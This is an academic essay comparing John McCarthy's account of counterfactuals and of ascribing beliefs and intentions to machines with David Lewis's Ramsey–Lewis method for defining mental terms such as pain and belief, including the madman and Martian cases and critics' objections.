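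McCarthy (1983), in *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals*, described what such a theory might contain. The skier is a stick figure with joints that he operates, his limbs have masses, and the hill has a shape. The slope and his joint movements determine whether he falls. The instructors learn the slope and his actual movements from the film, then work out what would have happened if he had moved his knees differently. The theory does not predict which movements a skier will make, so supposing that he bent his knees does not contradict it. An earlier version, McCarthy (1975), *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory*, treated the skier's will, his body and the external world as interacting machines. To ask what would have happened, we replace the signal from his mind to his body with one from outside.

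A complete physical theory might rule out that replacement, since it could imply that he would inevitably keep his knees straight. McCarthy seems to have had such cases in mind when he made the stronger claim in *Notes on Approximate Theories* (McCarthy 1980) that we often cannot even write axioms for these concepts that are consistent with what we know about the physical world.

McCarthy gave the instructors' theory a preferred status because it accounts for the experience of generations of skiers, so we can treat their conclusion as true of the world and not just of a stick figure. He also considered a weaker requirement, that the counterfactual be true in all good theories of skiing. He thought "If wishes were horses, beggars would ride" had no definite truth value because it belongs to no approximate theory.

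The internal question is whether the student would have stayed up, which the instructors can settle by applying their theory. The external question is whether the theory is good. The instructors' agreement about the film bears only on the internal question, because the film shows one turn with straight knees and none with bent knees. Evidence that bending the knees prevents falls has to come from other turns.

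### Deliberate action

McCarthy proposed to count what a machine does as a deliberate action if, with other intentions, it would have produced a different output. Suppose the time-sharing system does not intend to run Ann's job and refuses it. In the three-component theory, we change the intention and leave the quota and the tape drive as they are. If the drive is free, the system would then have run the job, so the refusal was deliberate. The refusal was not deliberate if the drive is broken, because the system would have refused anyway.

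Someone who looked only at the bits would find instructions and no deliberate action. McCarthy accepted that the concept of deliberate action may seem to vanish at this level of detail, but he did not think this was a reason to give it up. Older psychologists had divided the mind into a will, an intellect and other parts, which behaviourists dismissed as meaningless. McCarthy thought these parts might also have precise definitions within a suitable approximate theory.

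McCarthy treated free action similarly. In a theory where beings do what they believe will advance their goals, a belief of the form "I should do X now" sets off the action. The action was free if it would not have happened had the belief been "I shouldn't do X now". People could agree on whether an action was free relative to a given set of components and still argue about whether to accept those components. McCarthy did not think this was a complete account of free will, because moralists also want to know when someone deserves praise or blame.

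The test for deliberate action has trouble with outputs that have two sufficient causes. Suppose the system refuses Ann's job because it does not intend to run it. It never checks the drive, which happens to be broken. With a different intention, it would have checked the drive and refused anyway, so the test classifies the refusal as not deliberate. That seems wrong, since the intention did produce the refusal. We could add components for the steps that led to the refusal and ask whether those steps would have been different, but then the test would be about how the output came about rather than about the output itself.

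### Axioms for intention

The test takes the machine's intentions for granted, so McCarthy also had to explain what an intention is. He was tempted to say that a machine intends an action when it believes it will perform the action and also believes that it could do otherwise. He decided against this as a definition. Instead he proposed a predicate, intends(actor, action, state), with a suitable set of axioms, one of which would make the two beliefs sufficient for intention:

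if a believes in state s that it will do x and that it could do otherwise, then intends(a,x,s).

The rule does not work in reverse, because a machine may intend an action without having both beliefs if other axioms allow it. McCarthy did not supply those axioms.

Even as a sufficient condition, the rule seems too broad. The system may predict that it will run Ann's job late, and also that it could run the job on time by delaying someone else's. By this rule, the system intends to run her job late, but we would normally call the delay a side effect.

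Armstrong's account of intention, as McCarthy reports it, handles this case better. Armstrong required intention to include an element of servo-mechanism, a device that monitors its results and corrects its action until it reaches a target. A belief that one will act is then an intention only if it comes with a commitment to do the thing one way or another. If computer time unexpectedly became free, a system that intended to make Ann wait would find another way to delay her job, while one that merely expected the delay would run the job at once.

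McCarthy did not choose between these accounts, and thought there might be good reasons to let several versions of intention exist in the same formalism. By August 1983 he was using another version himself, in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*. In that paper, we may credit a machine with an intention when we can ascribe to it the belief that it will *attempt* the action. This version omits the belief that the machine could do otherwise, and it allows for intentions that we know will fail. The paper also describes an intention as an intermediate step in a causal chain. Many different stimuli may cause it, and it may or may not lead to action. Later formal definitions of intention developed the idea of commitment.

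All these versions face a problem about what counts as the same action. Graham White raised it in the open review of a later paper on counterfactuals, with an example Davidson took from J. L. Austin. A man points a gun that he believes is unloaded, pulls the trigger and shoots someone. He pulled the trigger intentionally but did not shoot the victim intentionally, even though the two were the same action. If the second place in intends(actor, action, state) stands for the event itself, ordinary logic lets us replace one description with the other and conclude that he intended the shooting. To avoid this, the predicate has to apply to an action under a description.

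### Lewis's closest possible worlds

The best-known rival to McCarthy's account of counterfactuals is Lewis's. His 1973 book *Counterfactuals* makes the truth of a counterfactual depend on which possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be, are most similar to ours. As McCarthy summarises it, "If he had bent his knees, he wouldn't have fallen" is true if the student stays up in the world most similar to ours in which he bends his knees. Lewis also held that other possible worlds are as real as this one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, most philosophers who use possible worlds do not accept that.

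McCarthy doubted that we could tell which world is closest. Perhaps the student's knees are stiff because of a childhood car accident, which happened because a mosquito annoyed his father at the wheel. Without the accident, he would have worried less, eaten more, and fallen anyway because he was too fat. McCarthy noted that ski instructors don't ordinarily consider such possibilities.

Defenders of Lewis can reply that the closest world has the same childhood and starts to differ only just before the turn. But Gallow explains in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories imply that either the laws would have been violated or the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. McCarthy's instructors avoid both consequences because the student's movements are inputs to their theory, and neither its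 laws nor the distant past determines them.

McCarthy's main objection was the practical one that Lewis's theory did not lead to programs that could evaluate useful counterfactuals. He argued in *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (McCarthy 1986) that neither Lewis nor Robert Stalnaker, who had proposed a similar theory, gave a way to find the closest world. He conceded that a few odd verdicts would hardly matter if the theory did lead to such programs. McCarthy's own method covers fewer sentences. We can easily evaluate "If x were 7, the point would be 20 units from the origin", but there is no obvious way to evaluate "If the point were 5 units from (2,2,2), it would be 10 units from the origin", because many points satisfy the condition. McCarthy was content to leave such sentences without a truth value.

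In *Counterfactuals for the Practical Man* (1990), McCarthy acknowledged that changing one component can be a special case of the closest-world theory, if the distance between two worlds is the number of components in which they differ. He thought approximate theories were harder to fit into the closest-world theory, and had explained in 1986 that they do not deal with whole worlds.

*Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy, 1999) gives a more developed version of the account. In the open review, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed his own theory of causal models, objected that everyone already assumes that other things stay the same, and that we need to know which things. His answer was the mechanisms that connect events. Suppose a captain orders a firing squad to shoot, everyone obeys and the prisoner dies. To judge whether he would still be dead if the first rifleman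 had not shot, we infer from the death that the captain gave the order, then alter only the mechanism that made the first rifleman obey. The others would still shoot, so the prisoner would still be dead.

Costello and McCarthy replied that their examples were more useful. For example, a driver who overtakes just before the top of a hill and believes he would have crashed if a car had been coming the other way will pass more cautiously in future. But they agreed that they had not explained where the components or mechanisms come from. This is a serious gap, because Ann's quota shows how much depends on the choice. McCarthy's account explains how people who share a theory can agree on a counterfactual, but it gives a program no general method for finding the right components.

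### Did the 1983 memo abandon the programme?

In his unpublished memo *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy rejects the search for an if-and-only-if definition of belief. His main example is a child who says, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has no definition of belief, but the ascription is useful because it covers more of the child's experience than a record of what the dog saw or a prediction of what the dog will do next. Together with the principle that Fido does what he thinks will achieve his goals, it helps the child understand the dog's behaviour.

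McCarthy gave two further reasons for thinking that no such definition guides us. First, people asked for one are initially puzzled and then give answers that are easily shown to be wrong. Second, whether someone ascribes a belief may depend on how the question came up, in ways the person later agrees are irrelevant. He cited no experiments for either claim. He concluded that researchers should study cases in which almost everyone agrees, and how beliefs in those cases relate to wants and intentions, instead of trying to find the limits of belief.

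The memo departs in one respect from the 1979 paper, which treated the legitimacy of an ascription as separate from its usefulness. The memo holds that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe them. Belief is then an ascription and not an intrinsic property, which is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's earlier argument that programmers build mental qualities into a program's structure.

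McCarthy nevertheless kept his method. To answer the worry that ascriptions are merely subjective, he appealed to second-order definitions, which allow different people and machines to have somewhat different rules. He had always wanted the criteria in β to stay rather vague. He also extended his use of definitions relative to an approximate theory. In 1979, every concept he knew how to define this way involved counterfactuals, though he allowed that there might be others. In the memo, belief itself is a term in an approximate theory.

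*Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* shows how this can leave room for exact definitions in restricted cases. There McCarthy supposes that an approximate concept p has a sufficient condition, suff, and a necessary condition, nec, which usually differ but may coincide for special cases:

∀x (special(x) → (nec(x) ↔ suff(x))).

In a particular grocery, for example, something is a lemon if and only if it is a small yellow fruit. Likewise, we might define belief exactly for one kind of time-sharing system without having a definition that also works for dogs.

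The memo therefore completes the 1979 method but leaves the boundary cases undecided, where people most want a definition to settle disagreements. The philosopher Papineau (1996) took a more moderate view. He agreed that terms that get their meaning from a theory are imprecisely defined, because nothing seems to decide which of the theory's assumptions belong to the definition. This is normally harmless because it leaves no doubt about what the term refers to, but when it does create doubt, we need to refine the definition. By that standard, McCarthy was right not to demand a definition from the child talking about Fido. But whether a thermostat has beliefs may depend on whether belief requires reasoning, so that case may need a more exact definition.

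## Ramsey–Lewis definitions of mental terms

McCarthy thought that mental concepts can't be defined one by one, just as "electron" and "quark" can't. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argued that there is a general method for defining a theory's new words using only words we understood before. Most philosophers of science at the time would have said that this usually can't be done. Lewis's method defines all the new words together, by their places in the theory that introduced them. In 1972 he applied it to mental words such as "pain" and "belief".

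### The detective's story

Lewis explained the method with a story in which a detective tells the people gathered in a country house how Mr Body was killed. X, Y and Z conspired to kill him. Seventeen years ago, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic. X then met Z in the billiard room, gave him a lead pipe, and later fired three shots into the study. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way before, so they know only what they learn about them from the story.

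The detective could have started with "There are three people, x, y and z, such that ..." and explained the death just as well. If his listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This follows from what the detective meant by "X" and from what Plum did, so they don't need to assume it for the sake of simplicity.

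Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the realizer of the story. If no three people come close to fitting it, the story is false and the names refer to nobody. Lewis thought we should say the same if two trios fit the story, even when the trios overlap. Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, but also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. By Lewis's rule, "Y" does not name Peacock, although Peacock set the bomb on either reading. This is hard to accept, and Lewis later relaxed the rule.

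### From a theory to a definition

The general method has five steps.

1. Separate the new terms, t₁ ... tₙ, from the old ones. An old term is any word that people understood before the theory came along. It may be mathematical, or a word like "because", and it need not describe anything observable.

2. Write the whole theory as one sentence, called its postulate: T[t₁ ... tₙ]. Lewis treats every new term as a name. Instead of "the bar is magnetic", for example, we can write "the bar has magnetism".

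3. Replace the new terms with variables and say that some things fit. The result is the Ramsey sentence, ∃x₁ ... ∃xₙ T[x₁ ... xₙ]. It contains only old terms, but it implies every old-term sentence that the postulate implies. Such a sentence doesn't mention t₁ ... tₙ, so if it follows from the claim that those particular things fit, it also follows from the claim that some things do.

4. Connect the new terms to the Ramsey sentence. Carnap did this with a conditional, ∃x₁ ... ∃xₙ T[x₁ ... xₙ] → T[t₁ ... tₙ]. If anything realizes the theory, then the new terms name things that realize it. The Ramsey sentence and the conditional are together equivalent to the postulate. Carnap took the Ramsey sentence to be the theory's factual claim and the conditional to be true by meaning alone.

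5. Add that only one group of things fits, and define each term by its place in that group. This step is Lewis's. For the first term, the definition is:

t₁ = the y₁ such that ∃y₂ ... ∃yₙ ∀x₁ ... ∀xₙ (T[x₁ ... xₙ] ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & ... & xₙ = yₙ)).

In words, t₁ is the first member of the only group that realizes the theory. No new term appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is explicit.

Carnap and Lewis agree about theories with exactly one realizer but disagree about the others. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis changed his mind about theories with several realizers.

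| Realizers | Carnap's conditional | Lewis in 1970 and 1972 | Lewis in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one | the terms name its members | the same | the same |
| none, and nothing comes close | leaves open what the terms name | the terms name nothing | the same |
| more than one | the terms name the members of one of them, but nothing settles which | the terms name nothing | the terms are ambiguous, at least sometimes |

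The 1994 view gives a better answer about Peacock. "X" is ambiguous between Plum and Green, but "Y" names Peacock either way.

Lewis demanded a unique realizer because we seem to understand the terms of a true theory without choosing arbitrarily among several candidates. He claimed that scientists can reasonably hope for a unique realizer, not that a theory could never have two. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* treats the uniqueness requirement as an empirical claim about language. If people learned that a theory had several realizers, their calling it false would support Lewis, and their calling it true would support Carnap. Lewis did not report any such test.

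The philosopher John Winnie published a proof that scientific theories cannot have unique realizers. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it affected his account, because Winnie let some old terms change their meaning when applied to a theory's new entities. For example, "bigger than" might keep its usual meaning for tables but get a different one for atoms. Lewis kept the meanings of old terms the same for all entities. The most important old term in his definitions of mental states is "causes", so the definitions depend on our already understanding what it means for one hidden state to cause another.

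Putnam had objected that a similar proposal of Carnap's would make the terms of a false theory meaningless. Lewis replied that "the moon of Venus" names nothing, yet we understand it because we know what it would name if Venus had a moon.

### A small theory of pain

Here is a theory with two mental terms, "pain" and "anxiety". Injury tends to cause pain, pain tends to cause wincing, pain tends to cause anxiety, and anxiety tends to cause trembling. Its Ramsey sentence is:

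∃x∃y (injury tends to cause x & x tends to cause wincing & x tends to cause y & y tends to cause trembling).

If we write T[x,y] for the part in brackets, the definition of pain is:

pain = the x such that ∃y ∀u∀v (T[u,v] ↔ (u = x & v = y)).

Pain is the first state in the only pair of states that fits the theory, and anxiety is the second. The theory describes pain partly by its effect on anxiety, but the definition of pain doesn't contain the word "anxiety". This solves the problem Lewis raised for behaviourists, who needed an order for defining mental states one by one.

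A small theory can easily have too many realizers. In the Ramsey sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for its crude theory of pain, y, z and w stand for the belief, the desire and the anxiety that pain produces, but nothing in the sentence distinguishes them. If four states satisfy the sentence, they still satisfy it when we swap y and z, so by Lewis's original rule none of the four terms names anything. The theory above avoids this because only anxiety has to cause trembling.

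Even so, that theory has another gap. A stubbed toe causes a signal in the nerve from the foot, and the signal tends to cause wincing and anxiety too, so it may fit x as well as any brain state does. We could exclude the signal by adding that tooth decay also tends to cause pain, since tooth decay does not set off the nerve from the foot. Lewis noted in 1970 that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers and more likely to have none.

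Belief needs slightly different treatment, because there are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions. Lewis treated belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in degrees relates objects to numbers. The theory then needs variables for propositions. It might include the claim that, for any p and q, someone who believes p and believes that if p then q tends to believe q.

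The old terms don't have to be more basic than the new ones. Lewis was willing to define the sensation of red as the state that red things typically cause in people who look at them in good light, and also to define red as the property that typically causes that sensation. Nobody could learn both words from these definitions, but both definitions could be correct. According to the University of Manchester's summary of a letter from Lewis to the philosopher Colin McGinn, Lewis also denied that a concept is more fundamental because it is used to define another.

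### Where the theory comes from

For mental words, Lewis proposed a theory made up of all the platitudes we can think of about how mental states, stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. A typical one is that someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus will tend to go into certain further states and move in certain ways. He also included platitudes that classify states, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Lewis required that everyone know each platitude, know that everyone else knows it, and so on, because he thought the meanings of our words are common knowledge in this sense.

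If we joined the platitudes with "and", one false platitude would make the whole theory false. Lewis preferred to require only that most of them be true. With three platitudes A, B and C, the postulate could be:

(A & B) ∨ (A & C) ∨ (B & C).

This protects the theory against a mistake, but it makes a second realizer more likely, because one state might make A and B true while another makes B and C true.

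Lewis also allowed for imperfect fit. Suppose that Y really went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Strictly speaking, the detective's story is then true of nobody, but we would still say that X is Plum. Lewis concluded that the terms should name the members of the nearest realizer, if it is near enough and no other is equally near. He admitted that nearness is hard to analyse, and in 1994 he added that the boundary between an imperfect fit and no fit is vague. For example, "dephlogisticated air", an eighteenth-century chemist's term, may or may not refer to oxygen. He thought that common-sense psychology was much closer to the truth than the chemistry behind that phrase.

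### From a definition to a brain state

Lewis's 1972 argument for identifying mental states with brain states has two premises:

Mental state M is, by definition, the occupant of causal role R. According to physiology, neural state N is the occupant of that role. Therefore, M is identical to N.

We establish the premise about M by reflecting on what a mental word means, and the premise about N by studying brains. The conclusion follows from these premises by the rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other, and no further assumption is needed. Lewis thought that the identification of pain with a brain state would follow in this way from the meaning of "pain" and the facts of physiology. He was opposing the usual view that scientists are free to make the identification and do so because it simplifies their theories.

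One of Lewis's examples from 1970 was a machine whose states we at first know only by their transitions, like the imaginary quota program. Suppose an engineer opens the machine running that program and finds that three voltage patterns, and no other three physical states, follow the table. It follows that S0, the state in which the program refuses a job, is one of those patterns.

The engineer has to show that these states, and no others, fit the table. If she shows only that they fit, we can still draw the conclusion by assuming that the original theory is true, since Lewis's version implies that it has a single realizer. Similarly, a physiologist who finds that a certain brain state follows injury and causes wincing has not yet shown that the state is pain, because the signal in the nerve from the foot also follows injury and causes wincing.

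The definition of pain does not require the state that occupies the pain role to be physical. Lewis thought that a pattern of neural activity occupied the role, but that we needed evidence to rule out a silicon chip or an enormous assemblage of beer cans. In a world full of spirits, a non-physical state might occupy it. So if pain is some state N, that identity is contingent, because another state could have occupied the role.

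Saul Kripke thought that "pain" names the same thing in every possible situation, so no other state could have been pain. Lewis asked the reader to imagine being in severe pain, and then to imagine a situation as similar as possible except that another state occupies pain's causal role and the reader is in that state. He claimed that nobody could tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. But if Kripke were right, the reader would be in pain in only one of them and could easily tell them apart. Lewis did not expect this argument to compel agreement. Someone who thinks that pain has a feel independent of its causal role will say that the situations feel different.

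### The role and the state that fills it

Lewis used "pain" for the state that fills the role, and "being in pain" for the shared property that role functionalists call "pain". A creature has that property if it is in whatever state fills the role for its kind.

Lewis thought role functionalists were wrong to call the shared property "pain", because pain causes wincing and the shared property does not. His example was meat fried in the Melbourne suburb of Footscray. The frying cooked the meat, but its property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some role functionalists reply that this view of causation would also mean that large-scale properties in other sciences have no effects.

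The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes Lewis's theory as reconciling the motives for functionalism with the motives for identifying mental states with physical states. Lewis called it an identity theory. In 1994 he wrote that he had no idea whether he was a functionalist, because people used the word in conflicting ways.

### The madman and the Martian

In a 1980 paper, Lewis tested his view on two imaginary cases. The madman is a human whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the pain, which makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. He has no wish to stop it. The Martian responds to injury much as we do, but he has no neurons, and his pain consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Alter, Howell and Kind's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* presents these cases as a puzzle about how a physicalist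 can allow for both kinds of pain.

The madman is not in pain if pain is whatever state plays the role in the individual concerned, and the Martian is not in pain if pain is the human brain state. Lewis answered that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in whichever state fills the role of pain in the appropriate population. For the madman that population is human beings, so he is in pain because he is in the state that usually has the causes and effects of pain in humans, even though it doesn't have them in him.

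As the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), Lewis listed four considerations for choosing a population. They work out as follows, with a mad Martian added:

| | Ordinary human (humans) | Martian (Martians) | Madman (humans) | Mad Martian (Martians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population is us | yes | no | yes | no |
| X belongs to it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
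| X is not exceptional in it | yes | yes | no | no |
| It is a natural kind, such as a species | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Counting conditions produces a tie for the mad Martian. Martians meet two of them, and so do humans, who are us and are a natural kind, so we have to give more weight to the population he belongs to. A similar tie can arise over how wide the population should be. If the madman's wiring were unusual among humans but normal among primates in general, humans and primates would each meet three conditions.

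A defender of Lewis can accept some of this vagueness, since there may be creatures for whom it is indeterminate whether they are in pain. It is harder to accept that the madman's being in pain depends on other people. If everyone with ordinary wiring died and only people like him were left, he would no longer be exceptional, and his state might stop counting as pain although nothing in his brain had changed, which is the anaesthesia in Schwitzgebel's title. Lewis could reply that the human population includes the dead, but then we could raise the same objection with a species in which the madman's wiring had always been the most common.

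At the end of the 1980 paper, which he reprinted with the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis insisted that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. He therefore could not say that only the label changes while the feeling stays the same. On his theory, how the madman feels depends partly on how other people are built.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extended the point to belief. He had earlier asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine his beliefs, desires and meanings. He now thought this was the right question only if Karl was a unique being. If Karl is human, we also have to consider what his states typically do in other humans.

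### Does common sense contain a theory that fixes meaning?

Nobody introduced the word "pain" the way a detective introduces "X". Lewis borrowed a story from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which our ancestors talked only about outward things and behaviour until a genius invented mental states to explain the behaviour. Lewis said that the story is a myth but may be a good one, in the sense that our mental words mean what they would have meant if it had been true. He called this a working hypothesis and said he had not tested it.

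Lewis's one piece of evidence for the myth was that it would explain why many philosophers had found behaviourism at least plausible and why the platitudes about the mind seem to be true by definition. This is weak support, because a very familiar truth can seem undeniable without being part of a definition. For example, few people would take seriously a report that stones had stopped falling, but "stone" does not mean something that falls.

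A better test is Lewis's claim that either pain doesn't exist or most of our platitudes about it are true. If we discovered that most of them were false, we might conclude that nobody had ever been in pain, or that people had been badly wrong about pain. Someone with a headache would probably prefer the second conclusion. If that conclusion is right, something other than the platitudes helps to fix what "pain" refers to.

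It is also unclear how much of a theory common sense contains. Raatikainen, in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, doubts that there is a stable and shared set of platitudes for every topic. Even if a community has one, he points out, most of its members may not know all of it, and the philosopher collecting the platitudes may not either. By 1994 Lewis thought that our knowledge of common-sense psychology is largely tacit, like our knowledge of grammar, and that we need examples to bring it out. This makes it more plausible that ordinary speakers have a theory, but harder to establish that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

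Common sense changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Freud's theory, parts of which once seemed to be common knowledge. In 1970 Lewis considered two ways to define the terms of a changing theory. We can use the current version, in which case the meanings keep changing, or the original version, in which case a historian of physics may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. He thought both options were defensible despite their drawbacks. The second is hardly available for mental terms, because by Lewis's own account there was no original theory.

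Other critics accept that platitudes define belief but deny that the platitudes describe causes. On their view, to ascribe a belief is to make sense of what someone does by the standards of good reasoning, and we can't learn how people *ought* to reason from a description of what tends to cause what. Some functionalists answer that the platitudes are idealizations, like the gas laws, and describe how normal people would think under ideal conditions. Others say that the standards are undemanding (for example, that people don't generally believe obvious contradictions) and that a system of causes can meet them.

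Defining mental states all at once also has a drawback. If pain is defined together with elaborate human beliefs, an animal without those beliefs can't share our pain. Lewis replied that states need only nearly fit the definition, but this requires a standard for how close the fit must be. In 1972 he described an extreme case, which he neither endorsed nor rejected, in which an essential part of the theory is that nobody ever believes they are in pain without being in pain. If the state that usually counts as that belief ever occurred in someone without the state that usually counts as pain, that person would no longer have any mental states, because nothing in them would realize the theory.

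George Bealer found a related difficulty in the belief that one is in pain. If pain is a functional property defined partly by its tendency to produce that belief, and the belief is defined by what it is about, the definitions seem circular. If the belief is instead about the state that fills the role, it is about something like nerve fibres. Role functionalists have proposed ways to avoid the circularity, but Bealer disputes them. Lewis could accept that the belief is about the state that fills the role, since he held that this state *is* pain.

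### Objections to the Ramsey sentence

Philosophers at the Australian National University and elsewhere have applied Lewis's method to many topics besides the mind, under the name "the Canberra Plan". Raatikainen argues that they have ignored serious problems with the Ramsey sentence. The best known is Newman's objection that to say there is a relation with a given structure is to say only how many things there are.

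The philosophers Carl Hempel and Israel Scheffler raised another objection. Suppose a theory consists only of the claims that everyone in state t winces and that everyone in state t trembles. If you see someone wince, the theory gives you some reason to expect trembling too, so observations can count for or against it. Its Ramsey sentence is the claim that there is some property such that everyone who has it winces and trembles. This is trivially true, because we can choose a property that nobody has, so no observation can count against it.

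Raatikainen also concludes that if the Ramsey sentence is a logical truth, then Carnap's conditional, "if the Ramsey sentence is true, the theory is true", is equivalent to the theory itself. Observations could then count against a sentence that Carnap took to be true by meaning alone.

Lewis's version does better on this point because it requires a unique realizer. If one person both winces and trembles, at least two properties fit the theory, one that nobody has and one that only this person has, so the Ramsey sentence with uniqueness added is not a logical truth. But by Lewis's original rule, the theory is then false and "t" names nothing, however well the theory predicts. The objection also has less force against his actual platitudes, in which injury *causes* pain and pain causes wincing, because a property that nobody has doesn't cause anyone to wince.

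Raatikainen's other main criticism, which doesn't depend on logic, is that we describe the role of pain or desire in everyday words, yet expect physiologists to discover which state occupies it. In his example, John wants to please his boss, notices that the boss is attending, and therefore assents to the boss's proposal. The boss may be in the room or on a video call, and John may assent by nodding or typing. No physical description covers all the ways to attend or assent, so a scientist who used only the vocabulary of physics could not tell that a state had this role.

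Raatikainen also questions whether the brain state causes the assent. Suppose John's desire is brain state P₁, but without P₁ he would have been in P₂, which would have been the same desire. He would then have assented anyway, so P₁ made no difference. This argument assumes that a cause must make a difference to its effect. Lewis could answer that P₁ produced the assent even if P₂ would have done so in its absence.

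The problem about everyday words is more serious, and Lewis had seen part of it. To say that a footballer kicked the ball to a team-mate already assumes a good deal about what she wanted and believed. Lewis suggested describing the movement by what it *would* have done: her leg moved in such a way that, if there were a ball in front of her and a team-mate some distance away, the ball would have gone to the team-mate. This description doesn't assume that she has a mind, and it could apply to a machine. It works well for kicking, but it is harder to see how it would work for assenting, because a nod counts as assent only by convention, and we would have to describe the convention without mentioning what anyone believes or intends.

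## How McCarthy's definition and Lewis's differ

Lewis replaces the mental terms in his postulate with variables to get a formula, T[x₁ ... xₙ], that is true of some groups of states and false of others. McCarthy's β(W,M,B) already has this form because, for a fixed world W and machine M, it is true of some belief predicates B and false of others. A belief predicate that meets McCarthy's criteria therefore corresponds to a realizer of Lewis's theory.

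Both men then needed a rule for getting from whatever fits the formula to what the machine believes. Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, distinguished three such rules and named them after Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis. Applied to β, they are:

- Ramsey: M believes p in s if some good predicate ascribes p, or ∃B (β(W,M,B) & B(s,p)).
- Carnap: M believes p in s if every good predicate ascribes p, or ∀B (β(W,M,B) → B(s,p)).
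- Lewis: M believes p in s if there is exactly one good predicate and it ascribes p.

McCarthy's rule about agreement among good predicates is the Carnap rule. The three differ unless exactly one predicate is good:

| Good predicates | Ramsey rule | Carnap rule | Lewis rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | M believes nothing | M believes everything | M believes nothing |
| one | M believes what it ascribes | the same | the same |
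| several | M believes whatever any of them ascribes | M believes only what they all ascribe | M believes nothing |

Suppose a time-sharing system refuses Ann's job in several of its states, and our only criterion is that it refuses whenever it believes her quota is used up. A predicate can then fit the criterion by ascribing this belief in all, some or none of the refusing states. By the Ramsey rule, the system has the belief in every refusing state. By McCarthy's rule, it never has the belief, because one of the predicates that fit ascribes it in no state. Under his rule, weak criteria produce too few beliefs rather than too many, which suits his advice to ascribe mental qualities conservatively.

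### Putnam's "On Properties"

McCarthy credited similar definitions to Putnam, not Lewis, citing "On Properties" (1970). Putnam was inclined to think that psychological properties reduce to physical ones, specifically to what he called functional states rather than to simple combinations of basic physical quantities. In a passage that Bealer quotes, Putnam gives two examples, which he calls crude: the property of having a certain machine table, and the property of having that table and being in a particular one of its states.

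When Putnam's second example is applied to the imaginary quota program, a computer is in S0 if there are three physical properties, P₂, P₁ and P₀, such that it always has exactly one of them, they follow one another according to the table, and it now has P₀. The three properties might be voltage patterns in one computer and gear positions in another. This definition uses the Ramsey rule, since it requires only that some three properties meet these conditions.

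Putnam called such a property second-order because its definition quantifies over other properties, although the property itself belongs to ordinary things such as computers. β is second-order in a different sense, because it applies to predicates. McCarthy's closest counterpart to Putnam's proposal is therefore the rule for individual beliefs, which quantifies over all the predicates that satisfy β. Putnam's examples also contain nothing like the sentence p, so they define when a computer is in S0 without connecting S0 to quotas.

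### States, sentences and endlessly many beliefs

In Lewis's small theory of pain, the variables stand for states, while McCarthy's B stands for a relation between states and sentences. Lewis's method also allows variables that stand for relations, since he treated belief as a relation between people and propositions.

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so giving each its own variable would make the postulate infinitely long. Lewis thought logicians could handle that with some trouble, but separate variables would also hide what beliefs have in common. If we treat belief as a relation, we can state in one clause that whoever believes "p and q" tends to believe p. Otherwise, we would need a new clause for every pair of sentences, and nothing would explain why the clauses are alike.

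A voltage pattern can cause a computer to refuse a job, but if belief is a relation to a proposition, it is unclear what physical relation a computer could have to one. The American philosopher Hartry Field, in "Mental Representation" (1978), divided the relation into two. On his account, a person believes that snow is white if they have a certain relation to a sentence in an internal system of representation, and that sentence means that snow is white. Functionalists can define the relation between the person and the sentence by its role. The relation between the sentence and what it means needs a theory of meaning, but that theory only has to cover a finite stock of words and the ways of combining them.

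Brian Loar, in *Mind and Meaning* (1981), used propositions to label functional states, much as we use numbers to label temperatures, so that logical relations among the propositions correspond to causal relations among the states. His account did not rely on internal sentences. Stephen Schiffer argued in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987) that neither common sense nor scientific psychology provides a theory that could define belief in this way. Schiffer also originated a popular metaphor for views like Field's, in which to believe p is to have a sentence that means p in one's "belief box", and to want p is to have such a sentence in one's "desire box". Bealer adopted the metaphor in *Self-Consciousness* (1997).

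McCarthy's approach is closer to Loar's than to Field's. For each sentence p, B picks out the set of states in which the machine believes p, and p is only a label from a language we chose. The quota program stores no sentences, so on Field's account it believes nothing, unless we count its record of the remaining runs as one. But Field can point to something inside the machine and ask what it means, while McCarthy has only the criteria in β to connect a label with a state.

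The two methods also differ in whose states they consider. Lewis asked which state usually fills a role in a population, whereas β is used to assess a predicate for a particular machine. A damaged system might run Ann's job in exactly those states in which other copies of the program would refuse it. By Lewis's method, the system may still believe that her quota is used up when it is in those states, because they play the role of that belief in the other copies. A belief predicate for this machine alone has to explain the machine's own behavior, and the belief that Ann is over quota doesn't explain why it runs her job. McCarthy comes closer to Lewis in preferring predicates that apply to a family of machines, but he doesn't require them.

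### Causes and standards of reasonableness

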